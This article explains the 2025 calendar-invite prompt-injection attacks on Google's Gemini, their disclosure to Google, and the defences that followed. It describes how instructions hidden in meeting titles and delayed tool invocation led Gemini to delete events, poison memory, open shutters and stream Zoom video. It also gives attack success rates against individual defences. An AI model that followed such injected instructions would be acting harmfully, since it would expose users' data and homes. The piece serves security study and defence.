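# The Calendar-Invite Attacks on Gemini: Disclosure to Google and Google's Mitigations

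## What the researchers reported to Google, and when

The calendar-invite attacks on Gemini are security demonstrations from 2025 in which text in the title of a meeting invitation took control of Google's AI assistants. Gemini is Google's family of large language models. It powers the company's chatbot on the web and on phones, and newer versions of Google Assistant, the voice helper on Android devices. People let Gemini read their email and calendars, and some let it operate the lights and heating at home. An attacker who knew a person's email address could use that access by sending an invitation and waiting for the person to ask Gemini about the week's meetings.

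Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion in Haifa and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach developed the attacks, reported them privately to Google in February 2025 and presented them publicly that August. According to the biographies in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the DEF CON programme entry for one of their talks, Yair led a research team that looked mainly for flaws in Windows, Cohen was writing a doctorate on physical systems controlled by software, and Nassi sat on the board of the Black Hat security conferences in Asia and Europe. Cohen and Nassi had also worked together on Morris-II, a prompt that spreads like a worm from one AI application to the next. The team uses the word "promptware" for prompts written to act as malware against an application built on a language model.

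### How a meeting title could steer Gemini

The underlying weakness is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as an email or an invitation, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Google's security team defined indirect injection in much the same way in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), and listed calendar invitations among the possible carriers. The cause is hard to remove. A language model takes in its instructions and the content it is processing as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, as TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* explained in connection with a later attack by a different team.

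The effects of an injected instruction depend on what the model is connected to. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Gemini as a coordinating model, called the orchestrator, and a set of agents. The orchestrator talks to the user, breaks each request into tasks and assigns them to the agents. Each agent works with one service, such as Gmail, Calendar or Google Home, through a set of permitted actions called tools. The Calendar agent, for instance, has tools for listing, creating and deleting events.

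Google had built two barriers into this design. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, so the Calendar agent cannot call the Google Home agent directly. Each agent's working material stays private, so the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. But the Calendar agent's output consists largely of text that other people wrote.

Suppose a user asks for the week's meetings. The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns a list with their titles. One title, written by the attacker, contains instructions addressed to Gemini. The orchestrator's context, the running text the model uses to decide what to do next, now contains both these instructions and the user's own request. The instructions can then trigger any agent the user has connected. The attack can succeed even if both barriers work as designed, because the Calendar agent has to return its results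 to the orchestrator to be useful.

The victim never has to click on anything suspicious. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the user only has to do something that people do several times a day. The same text could also be placed in the subject of an email or the title of a shared document. Whether a stranger's invitation appears in a calendar depends on the owner's settings, a point that Google and the team later disputed. The researchers ran every experiment on their own accounts.

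The researchers sorted the possible consequences into five classes. One, short-term context poisoning, affects only a single conversation. In one demonstration, Google Assistant read out a string of abuse when the user asked about meetings. Another, long-term memory poisoning, plants disinformation in "Saved Info", the facts Gemini keeps about a user between conversations, so it returns in later sessions. In a third, tool misuse, the attacker makes the agent that read the invitation misuse the service it controls, as when the Calendar agent deleted one of the user's events.

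The remaining two classes are automatic agent invocation and automatic app invocation. In the first, an attack on one agent triggers another. A calendar title led the Google Home agent to open the windows of an apartment. In the Tel Aviv demonstration that opens WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), what opened were motorised shutters, and the lights and the boiler also responded. The second class goes outside Gemini and starts other apps on an Android phone. In the example, Zoom opened and streamed video of the user into the attacker's meeting.

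The paper lists fourteen attack scenarios across the five classes, but not all of them are new demonstrations. For memory poisoning, the team relied on earlier work by another researcher, Johann Rehberger. The worm, which would mail itself to a victim's contacts, is an extrapolation from the theft of email data that the team did carry out. The DEF CON abstract lists fifteen exploits, possibly because the team performed the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email.

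### Delayed tool invocation and the earlier reports

Google had already guarded against the simplest version of this attack. Rehberger, an independent security researcher, noticed the guard in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called. He described it in *Google Gemini*, published on his blog, Embrace The Red, in early 2024. Instructions hidden in content that Gemini processed could make it call harmless extensions such as flight search, but not the extension that opened the user's email and documents. Google had blocked that extension for any conversation turn in which untrusted content came in.

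The block covered only that turn. Delayed tool invocation exploits this gap with an injected instruction that triggers an action only after the user sends a later, ordinary reply. By then the newest message is the user's own, and the system treats the action as something the user requested. In Rehberger's demonstration, an email caused Gemini to fetch a document about cats from his Google Drive one turn after he had asked about the email.

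A document about cats is harmless, and Rehberger judged the impact limited at the time because Google had recently closed a route an attacker could have used to steal the data. But he added that the impact would be high if Gemini gained extensions that could write or post as well as read. By 2025, Gemini could delete appointments and switch on a boiler.

After Rehberger's first report, in November 2023, Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but he could not tell what it planned to do. According to the news site Techzine, Google restricted how Gemini displays links, which blocked the known means of getting data out, but then took no further steps against the underlying technique. In December 2024, Rehberger reported that the same delay could be used to put false entries into Gemini's long-term memory. His test document made Gemini save a record that he was 102 years old. He writes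 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* that Google rated the likelihood and impact of abuse as low, although the ticket left open the possibility that the product team would fix the issue.

That rating had some justification, because the victim had to upload a malicious document and then keep chatting, and Rehberger himself compared the attack to phishing. An invitation title removes the first requirement, because it arrives without the victim choosing to open anything. Rehberger's memory attack became public in February 2025. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for it dated 11 February, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Eleven days later, Nassi, Cohen and Yair filed their own report. By then, Google had known about delayed tool invocation for about fifteen months.

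Nassi, Cohen and Yair credit Rehberger for the memory attack on their project website, and WIRED traces the delayed trigger to his demonstrations of February 2024 and February 2025. The three researchers applied the technique more widely, and Rehberger told WIRED that they had "really showed at large scale, with a lot of impact" how things could go wrong.

### From the report to publication

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and holding back publication while the vendor fixes it. Nassi and colleagues use the older name, "responsible disclosure". They sent Google a detailed report and videos of the attacks through its bug bounty programme. At the same time, they asked a few Google employees to pass the matter on to the right people. Google asked for 90 days to "identify, develop, and deploy mitigations". The team agreed and offered to help.

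| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | The researchers file the report and videos | 0 |
| 6 March | They meet Google by video call | 12 |
| 23 May | Ninety days from the report run out | 90 |
| 13 June | Google publishes a blog post on Gemini's layered defences | 111 |
| 26 June | Google asks the team to print its statement in the paper | 124 |
| 6 August | The team presents the attacks at Black Hat in Las Vegas | 165 |
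| 10 August | The team presents them again at DEF CON | 169 |
| 16 August | The paper appears on a preprint server | 175 |

Black Hat (2025) scheduled its briefings for 6 and 7 August, and Conference Intel's *Invoking Gemini for Workspace Agents with a Simple Google Calendar Invite* lists the Black Hat talk on the first day. The paper was in circulation before its preprint date, since Witts's (2025) conference report of 7 August, *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, linked to the full study.

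Google therefore got 75 days more than it had asked for. Nassi and colleagues mention no second deadline, and the real one was probably the conference date. In its statement for the paper, Google says it accelerated its fixes "in preparation for the coordinated disclosure", which suggests both sides were working towards a known date.

The first public sign of the case was a Google post of 13 June, three weeks after the 90 days had run out and 54 days before the Black Hat talk. The post thanked Nassi, Cohen and Yair among Google's research partners but did not describe their attack. On 25 June Black Hat announced its programme of briefings, and the next day Google asked the researchers to include its response in their paper. It is unclear whether the announcement prompted the request. The researchers printed a short version of the response near the front of the paper and the full text in an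 appendix.

Accounts of the contact in between differ slightly. The paper records one virtual meeting, on 6 March, but Nassi and colleagues mention "virtual meetings" on the project website, and WIRED reported that the researchers met the teams who worked on the flaws "over recent months". These accounts are compatible if there were other meetings that the paper doesn't mention. Any later meetings would have given the researchers a chance to comment on the fixes as Google developed them, whereas on 6 March, twelve days after the report, Google can hardly have had much to show them. The paper does say that the researchers answered Google's questions throughout the process.

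It is also slightly unclear which programme received the report. In its statement, Google names its AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP), through which outsiders report flaws in its AI products. But Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced the dedicated AI VRP only on 6 October 2025, more than seven months after the filing. Before that, as Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* explains, its Abuse VRP handled AI reports. Google was already using the newer name in June 2025, which probably explains why the researchers say they dealt with the "Abuse and AI VRP team".

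The only public evidence that Google paid the team a bug bounty is one sentence in the trade press by Witts, who gives no amount. The researchers mention no payment in the paper or on the website, and Google mentions none in its statement. Kotsovinos and Flynn write that Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues by October 2025, but do not list individual awards. A payment is plausible, since Google accepted the report and acted on it.

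## Google's account of its fixes and layered defences

Google accepts that any single safeguard will sometimes fail. Its post of 13 June 2025 described a layered defence, with several independent safeguards at different stages, so that one may stop an attack that another has missed. Google said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot. That aim is relevant to the calendar attack because the attack took only an email address and a few lines of plain English.

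### Five safeguards between the question and the answer

Suppose again that a user asks for the week's meetings and one of the titles contains an attacker's instructions. Content classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, first check the material Gemini has fetched and filter out malicious instructions. Gemini leaves out any items that look malicious and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if every item looks malicious. Google built the classifiers with a catalogue of attacks it had compiled with outside researchers through its reward programme. Google's examples are emails and files, but the same check on an event title would remove the attacker's text before Gemini could act on it.

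Content that gets past the classifiers goes to the model, surrounded by short security instructions. These remind the model to do what the user asked and ignore any commands in the content, a technique Google calls security thought reinforcement. A diagram in the post also shows an extra reasoning step that can block an answer. However, the model still reads the attacker's instructions alongside Google's and could follow them instead.

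The next safeguard applies to Gemini's output, where links and images are written in Markdown, a simple formatting code. Gemini does not display images from external addresses, because the app would have to contact the address to load the image, and the address can contain stolen text. Google says this made EchoLeak, a flaw that leaks data in this way without a click from the victim, "not applicable to Gemini". Google checks ordinary links with Safe Browsing, its service for recognising dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with the words "suspicious link removed".

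The user confirmation safeguard requires the user to approve a sensitive operation before Gemini carries it out. In Google's illustration, a user asks Gemini to delete everything on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it has found and asks whether to go ahead. Of the five safeguards, this one probably matters most for the calendar attacks, because it can work even when the injection goes undetected. It also counters delayed tool invocation, because the confirmation request names the action, so a user who has only said "thanks" would learn that Gemini was about to open the windows. Google does not say that Gemini will always ask, only that risky operations "may trigger" a request.

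Finally, when a safeguard blocks something, the user sees a notice with a link to a help article. The notice doesn't block anything itself, but it alerts the user to an attempted attack. Google gives the wording on its help page for administrators of Workspace, its suite of Gmail, Calendar, Docs and related services. "Some content was excluded for security reasons" appears when some of the messages or documents are suspicious. "A security risk was identified and blocked" appears when all of them are, or when the conversation itself contains an injection.

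### Hardening the model, and testing it

Google also changed the model underneath these safeguards through adversarial training, which it calls model hardening. This means training the model on examples of attacks together with the responses it should have given. Google DeepMind published this work about three weeks before the June post, in a short public summary, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), and a full evaluation, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The evaluation is the most detailed evidence Google has offered for any part of its defence.

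Each test simulated the theft of a private detail, such as a passport number, from an invented conversation. After that conversation, the user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation containing the attacker's text, which the team calls the trigger. In the calendar version, the attack succeeded if Gemini copied the private detail into the description of an event that the attacker had shared with the user.

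Shi and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding the trigger x that maximises the expected value of A(M(u, d, x), d). Here u is the user's request, d is the private detail and M(u, d, x) is the model's output. A equals 1 if that output contains a correct command sending d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker does not know d in advance, so a good trigger has to work across many conversations. The attack success rate is the average of A over 500 conversations not used in the search for the trigger.

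Three automated methods searched for effective triggers. Actor-Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) refine instructions written in ordinary language. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps the ones that help. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one method had a success rate above 70% in every scenario, and a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to produce.

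The team then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and attacked each in two ways. In the non-adaptive test, the attacker used triggers prepared against the undefended model, while in the adaptive test the attacker searched for triggers with the defence switched on. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods in the calendar scenario.

| Defence | How it works | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
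|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes injections, with examples, before the retrieved content | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers throughout the content and tells the model not to trust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the content | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that is statistically unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
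| Retrieved data classifier | Checks whether the output follows instructions found in the content | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the content, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Checks whether the output makes sense given the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Most of these defences did badly once the attacker could adapt. Spotlighting held Actor-Critic to an 18.0% success rate in the non-adaptive test, but the rate rose to 82.4% in the adaptive one. In two rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the non-adaptive one. Shi and colleagues suspect that the search sometimes gets poor feedback from a defended model that is still just as vulnerable, so a real attacker could use the trigger from the non-adaptive attack. The higher figure in each row is therefore the fairer measure of a defence.

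The Warning, one of two defences that held up well, resembles security thought reinforcement in that both put security instructions next to untrusted content. Its result gives that safeguard some support. The position of the instructions seems to matter a great deal, since in-context learning places its defensive instructions before the retrieved content and failed almost completely. A practical drawback of the Warning is that people sometimes want an assistant to pass private information to someone they trust, and a blanket instruction not to expose it interferes with that.

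For Gemini 2.5, the team used successful attacks to train the model. They generated thousands of triggers, produced a safe response to each with the help of the Warning, and used the user instruction classifier to discard any response that still followed the attacker's instructions. They then trained the model on the remaining examples. They included the email tool in training but left out the calendar tool, to test whether the defence would extend to it.

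The three attacks succeeded less often on the hardened Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0, by an average of about 47 percentage points across six comparisons, and the team saw no noticeable loss of ability on ordinary tasks. With email, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, Actor-Critic's from 66.2% to 40.8% and Beam Search's from 74.8% to 4.2%. With the calendar, Beam Search's fell from 98.6% to zero and Actor-Critic's from 96.8% to 59.6%, but TAP's fell only from 100% to 94.6%, so the best attack through a calendar invitation still worked nearly every time when the model had no other defences.

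The strongest result for Google's approach came from adding the Warning to Gemini 2.5, the hardened model. TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell to 6.2%, compared with 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 alone and 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the Warning. This is direct evidence that layers help. Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion in its summary, adding that "no model is completely immune".

These figures don't measure the risk that Gemini users faced in 2025. The team tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in the product, so the real risk should have been lower. But every test attack tried to obtain one extra command within a single turn, while the calendar attacks often waited for a later message, and some chained several steps together. Shi and colleagues caution that the Warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely and may struggle with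 more complex attacks.

Hardening may still have made a difference to the reported attacks. Nassi and colleagues cite Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro as examples of the models behind the assistants they studied, and both predate the hardened 2.5 family.

### What Google says it did in response to the report

In the full version of the statement that Nassi and colleagues printed, Google says it mobilised several dedicated teams across the Gemini app and Workspace, Trust & Safety, and AI Safety. It credits the three researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

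Few of Google's measures were of a new kind. Google says that it "reprioritized" work already under way, and that its measures "rolled out or improved" existing features. It strengthened user confirmation and applied it to operations involving Workspace data, interactions between applications, and control of devices. It improved the detection of suspicious links and Gemini's defences against hostile instructions in content that the user provides. It also deployed a content classifier, which comes closest to a new measure. The short version also mentions "Trust Level Policies" for web addresses, which Google does not explain. Google deserves some credit for having so much already in progress, because it had been running automated attacks on successive Gemini models since early 2024. The February report therefore mainly changed how quickly and how widely Google did the work.

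Google does not sort its measures by the researchers' five threat classes. The matching below is an inference from how each measure works.

| Measure | Where it acts | Threat classes it should address |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | On retrieved content | All five, since each begins with a poisoned item |
| Security thought reinforcement and model hardening | In the model | All five |
| Image and link handling | On Gemini's output | Short-term context poisoning that produces phishing or spam links; automatic app invocation that relies on a malicious link |
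| User confirmation | Before an action | Tool misuse; automatic agent invocation; automatic app invocation |
| Notices to users | After a block | None directly |

The operations that require user confirmation closely match the most alarming demonstrations. Deleting an appointment involves Workspace data, starting Zoom is an interaction between applications, and opening the shutters is control of a device. Google does not list changes to Saved Info among these operations, so protection against long-term memory poisoning seems to depend on detecting the injection or on the model ignoring it.

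To test the fixes, Google reran the prompts and scenarios from the research "along with numerous variations", and it reports that the defences proved robust against the reported attacks. It does not give success rates or the number of variations. Google's own researchers had shown in May that retesting with old prompts can mislead. When Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts with triggers developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 92% on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They wrote that without further adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that the new model was more robust than it is. Google's check of the calendar fixes could have the same problem if the variations only reworded the old prompts and did not try to beat the new defences, but Google does not say which kind it used.

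### When the fixes reached users

On 13 June, Google wrote that it was "in the process of rolling out" the classifiers it had built. In the short statement, Google says it deployed the mitigations to all users before the disclosure. (The printed sentence has its words out of order, but no other reading makes sense.) Both claims can be true if the rollout finished between mid-June and the Black Hat talk on 6 August, but Google has published no completion date.

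On 26 June, Google asked the researchers to print its statement. If the text already included the sentence about all users, then either the rollout ended within two weeks of the post or Google was describing what it expected to be true by August, which would be normal in a statement written for later publication. Nassi and colleagues' remark that the safeguards "were ineffective or weren't deployed" refers to the time of their study, so it does not show which is right.

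In August, Andy Wen, senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, told WIRED that Google was taking the vulnerabilities "extremely seriously" and that malicious hackers had not exploited them. He said the research had directly "accelerated" the rollout of defences, including machine-learning detection and wider use of confirmation. Google also said in its statement that it had sped up existing plans. Wen explained the use of confirmation by saying, "Sometimes there's just certain things that should not be fully automated". His remark suggests that Gemini had been able to do too much without confirmation, since it could operate a boiler in response to a "thank you".

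Wen also said that Google's models can detect signs of injection at three stages: when a prompt comes in, while the model is working out its response, and in the response itself. The safeguards from the June post fit these stages fairly well, with classifiers at the start, security thought reinforcement in the middle and link removal at the end. Wen said of prompt injection, "It's going to be with us for a while", but hoped that ordinary users would eventually not have to worry about it much.

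Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* quotes a stronger statement from Wen, which circulated at about the same time, that Google "fixed this issue before it could be exploited", thanks to Nassi and the team. The article does not name the outlet that obtained the quotation, but it was probably Bleeping Computer, a security news site. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* credits that site for the story and also reports that Google had issued a fix and credited the researchers. The researchers had exploited the flaw themselves before they reported it, so Wen's statement cannot be literally true. Wen presumably meant that no criminal had exploited it first, which is what WIRED reported.

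### Google's account in 2026

By April 2026, Google was describing its defence less as a set of safeguards and more as a routine for updating them. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The 2 April post comes from the same Google security team that wrote the June 2025 one.

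The routine begins with a central catalogue of attacks, collected from Google's own testers, its automated attack systems, outside researchers in the reward programme and public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, check that it is not a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. A tool named Simula then generates variants. Google uses some to retrain its classifiers and holds others back to test them. It also uses the variants to revise the security instructions it gives to language models and to harden Gemini further. A report like the one from February 2025 would now be the starting point for a set of related test cases.

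Gavish separates these slower measures from what he calls deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. They include user confirmation, the cleaning of web addresses, and tool chaining policies. The last of these, which the June 2025 post did not list, govern how Gemini may use one tool after another, so they apply directly to automatic agent invocation, where reading a calendar led to a command for Google Home. Google manages these rules centrally and can change them with a configuration update, so it can block a newly reported attack before retraining a model.

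Google now also measures its defences by simulating attacks on Workspace applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence, and comparing the results. This would address one limitation of the 2025 evaluation, which tested the model without its surrounding safeguards. Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks, but the only figure in the post is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data.

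## The researchers' account of the defences and the remaining risk

Nassi and colleagues list Google's five safeguards from the June 2025 post, then assess them in one sentence, saying that they "were ineffective or weren't deployed" at the time of the study. They don't say which description fits which safeguard. This matters because Google could fix a missing safeguard by releasing it, but would need to redesign one that was running and failed.

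The content classifiers were probably missing when the researchers reported the attacks, since Google was still rolling them out almost four months later. Protection for home devices was probably missing too. Nicolas Lidzborski of Google discussed the calendar attack at a security conference in March 2026. According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), an unofficial summary of his talk, Google had protected users' data but had overlooked the actions Gemini could take at home. No public evidence settles whether Google was already placing security instructions around untrusted content. The researchers do not report retesting Gemini after the fixes, so their remark applies only to Gemini as it was around the time of their report.

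### The safeguards the researchers proposed

The paper also proposes its own safeguards and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that would remain if five of them were in place.

The researchers propose context isolation, which keeps each agent's working material private, but they describe it as already part of Gemini when the attacks succeeded. The malicious title was in the Calendar agent's output, which isolation lets through, so the proposal mostly preserves an existing defence.

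The limits on chaining also build on an existing Gemini rule that only the orchestrator may start an agent. They add that when one agent uses several tools in a single inference (one run of the model), the user would have to approve every tool after the first. If a request to list the week's meetings also led the Calendar agent to delete one, Gemini would have to ask the user before deleting it. But the limit seems to reset with each run, and delayed tool invocation moves the harmful action into a later run.

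Control-flow integrity could cover that case. In software security, the term means keeping a program to the paths its developers intended. Here it means that Gemini needs the user's approval for operations that involve outside data. A stricter version bars Gemini from starting another agent or changing Saved Info after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. Neither version depends on recognising an attack. To keep the shutters closed, though, the rule would still have to apply when the user says "thanks", and the researchers don't specify how long it lasts. The strict version would also block some useful requests, such as reading an invitation and then turning on the heating before the guests arrive.

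Input and output validation uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to look for abnormal text going into or coming out of agents. The researchers suggest a dictionary of offensive words and a search for the @ sign, which they say is needed to call an agent. Both checks are crude. The @ search, for example, would flag many harmless calendar titles, such as "Lunch @ Rosa's", and miss the invitation title that opened Zoom, which had no @ sign.

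The last of the five is A/B testing, in which Gemini would generate one response with the outside data and another without it, and check with the user if the two differed. Gemini responds to "thanks" by opening the shutters when the poisoned calendar is in its context, but would presumably just reply politely without it. The method suits actions better than text, since any summary of the week's meetings will change if the calendar is missing. Google DeepMind's user instruction classifier, which judged an output by the user's request alone, used a similar idea and did best of the eight defences in that evaluation, which gives the proposal some indirect support.

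The researchers also recommend a countdown with a cancel button, notices about completed actions and a way to reverse them. They leave the countdown out of their estimate because it relies on the user to stop an attack. But the chaining limits, the milder control-flow rule and A/B testing also depend on the user's answer to a confirmation prompt. A confirmation is safer than a countdown because nothing happens if the user ignores it, but people can get used to clicking yes. In the summary of his talk, Lidzborski warns that users will eventually "just become approval bots".

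### How the proposals compare with Google's measures

| Researchers' proposal | Closest measure Google has described |
|---|---|
| Context isolation | No new measure; the researchers describe it as already present |
| Limits on chaining | Tool chaining policies, which Gavish described in 2026 |
| Input and output validation | Rules for links and images, but machine-learning classifiers for malicious instructions |
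| Control-flow integrity | User confirmation for risky operations |
| A/B testing | None |

Google and the researchers are closest to agreement on user confirmation, but Google asks for it when an action is risky, such as deleting an event, while the researchers would ask for it when outside data is involved. Google may since have moved towards their approach. The summary of Lidzborski's talk describes tracking where data came from and restricting what the assistant may do next, for example by blocking requests to outside addresses once it has read Workspace data. It is unclear how much of this design runs in Gemini, but the conference's abstract, [un]prompted's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), lists chaining policies among the defences for Gemini and Workspace.

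Gavish says Google simulates attacks with a defence switched on and then off to measure how well the defence works. This differs from comparing runs with and without outside data, which Google has not publicly discussed.

The researchers prefer simple rules to classifiers for some checks because rules are less exposed to adversarial attacks and often easier to build. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for inputs that a model, such as a classifier, misjudges. Google DeepMind's adaptive tests showed how effective such a search can be.

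According to the summary, Lidzborski argued that fixed rules are weak when they inspect text, because an attacker can disguise an instruction so that a filter misses it but the language model still understands it. He was just as critical of classifiers, and wanted fixed rules to govern what the assistant may do. By that standard, the researchers' control-flow rules and chaining limits are stronger proposals than the word list or the search for the @ sign.

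Google's other publications also favour combining different kinds of defence. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) combine fixed controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning, though they call their framework "aspirational". Gavish lists filters for particular text patterns among the quick fixes for Google to use while it retrains its models. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair reports that Google has since blocked tool chaining triggered by injected instructions, but he still calls existing approaches "insufficient".

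### How the researchers scored the risk

The team rated the attacks using a method adapted from threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each threat is rated for impact and likelihood, and a grid combines the two ratings into a risk level from very low to critical.

The overall impact is the highest of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. For opening the windows, the financial impact is negligible and the operational impact minor, because the user can easily close them again. The safety impact is severe, since a burglar could climb in. The privacy impact is critical, since someone could photograph the residents, so the overall impact is also critical.

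Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The table shows the scores for the window-opening attack, first as the team demonstrated it and then with the proposed safeguards.

| Factor | As demonstrated | With the proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (someone with doctoral-level AI skills) |
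| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge needed | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (details of how the safeguards work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (an everyday request) | 2 (an everyday request) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The researchers rate an attack that averages 2.4 or more as "very likely", and a very likely attack with critical impact as a critical risk. The label "very likely" can mislead, because the six factors measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. An attack can be rated very likely even if Andy Wen of Google was right when he told WIRED that prompt injection attacks in the real world were "exceedingly rare". The factors also leave out the victim's calendar settings, although the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that these affect whether the invitation gets into the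 calendar.

The headline result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The paper's own list has four critical risks, two very high and four high, which is 10 of 14, or 71%. Counting the Zoom attack twice, as the abstract for the team's DEF CON talk apparently does, would give 11 of 15, or 73%.

The percentage is a share of the scenarios that Nassi, Cohen and Yair chose to analyse, although their project website describes it as a share of "the risks posed by Gemini to users". Opening the windows, starting the boiler and switching on the lights count as three threats, although they use the same method. The high ratings are for privacy and safety. No threat scores above moderate for financial damage or above minor for operational damage, so Witts went beyond the paper in reporting that the attacks cause severe financial and operational damage.

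### The risk that remains

With the proposed safeguards, the six scores are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". An unlikely attack with critical impact is a medium risk. On this basis, the researchers rate six of the fourteen risks as medium, four as low and four as very low.

Raising any factor that is not already at its maximum by one point would bring the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely". The windows would then return to high risk, as would the other five risks in the medium group: Zoom streaming, the theft of emails, the theft of meeting details, phishing and the worm.

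The researchers expect "0-click" promptware against applications that process incoming data automatically, such as Apple's notification summaries. Such an attack scores 3 for user interaction instead of 2. They also warn of untargeted attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a public Google Maps listing and waits for any user's assistant to read it.

The scores for equipment and preparation time are also questionable. Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini 2.0 cost under $10 each. The model had no defences against them, so this does not refute the estimate that an attacker would need a cluster of processors and months of work, but it suggests the estimate may be too high.

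Nassi and colleagues based the lower scores on their judgement of what an attacker would need to defeat their safeguards. They did not build the safeguards or attack them. They also gave all five threat classes the same six scores, even though the protection differs greatly. Automatic agent invocation has all five safeguards against it, while tool misuse has only the limits on chaining. Getting past one confirmation rule would presumably take less equipment and time than getting past all five safeguards.

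In the body of the paper, the reassessment covers only the researchers' own five proposals and assumes they are in place, so the estimate can't show how well Google's fixes worked. The abstract could suggest otherwise, because it mentions reassessing the risk "in response to deployed mitigations" and says in the next sentence that Google "deployed dedicated mitigations".

### Nassi's view of the industry

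On the project website, the researchers blame a decade of academic work on fooling image classifiers for teaching security professionals to regard attacks on AI products as exotic. That work usually assumed expensive hardware, specialist skills and full access to the target model, but an attack through an invitation written in plain English needs none of these. The safeguards in the researchers' estimate would, in effect, bring some of those obstacles back.

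The researchers want their work to change attitudes, as the remote hacking of a Jeep Cherokee did for connected cars in 2015. They also believe that applications built on language models are now more susceptible to promptware than to traditional attacks on a program's memory, but they offer no measurements to support this comparison.

Nassi told WIRED that companies are building language models into applications but "security is not being integrated at the same speeds". He was most concerned about humanoid robots and self-driving cars, where a successful attack could injure someone. Gemini's history supports his point about speed in Google's case, since delayed tool invocation still worked more than a year after the company learned of it.

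## Where the two accounts conflict, and what later tests showed

Google and the researchers agree that Gemini had a real weakness and that Google needed to fix it. They disagree about whether the attacks were "theoretical", whether the team's test calendars had ordinary settings, and what to conclude from how rarely criminals use such attacks. Much of the public evidence on whether the fixes held comes from Or Yair, one of the original three researchers, who had attacked Gemini again by August 2025.

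### Whether the attacks were theoretical

Google used the word "theoretical" in both versions of its statement. It referred to "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques" in the short version and wrote in the full one that the research "demonstrated theoretical scenarios". The second phrase is odd because a scenario that has been demonstrated is normally no longer theoretical.

Nassi and colleagues call their attacks practical in the paper's title, and stress that they attacked a system "in production", meaning the service ordinary people use. They write that they filmed demonstrations of all 14 threats. The February report came with videos, so Google had seen attacks working about four months before it asked the team to print its statement.

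The claim of 14 demonstrations doesn't quite match the rest of the paper. The team describes its own experiments for eleven of the scenarios, but not for disinformation, phishing or the worm. For phishing, the researchers had made Gemini recommend a crowdfunding project and show a link to it, and they argue that an attacker could just as easily link to a page that collects passwords. That is a small change, but a victim would still have to type in the password. The worm needs several further steps that the team didn't carry out. Phishing and the worm both count towards the paper's headline figure, so two of the ten threats it rates as high to critical are supported by argument rather than experiments.

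For disinformation, the paper relies on Johann Rehberger's earlier demonstration of memory poisoning. But in SafeBreach's 2026 post, Yair writes that the team's method had failed to make Gemini save anything to long-term memory, as if Google had "a stricter check" on that feature. Google may have tightened that check after Rehberger's report of December 2024. One of Google's barriers seems to have held against the team in early 2025, but the paper does not mention it.

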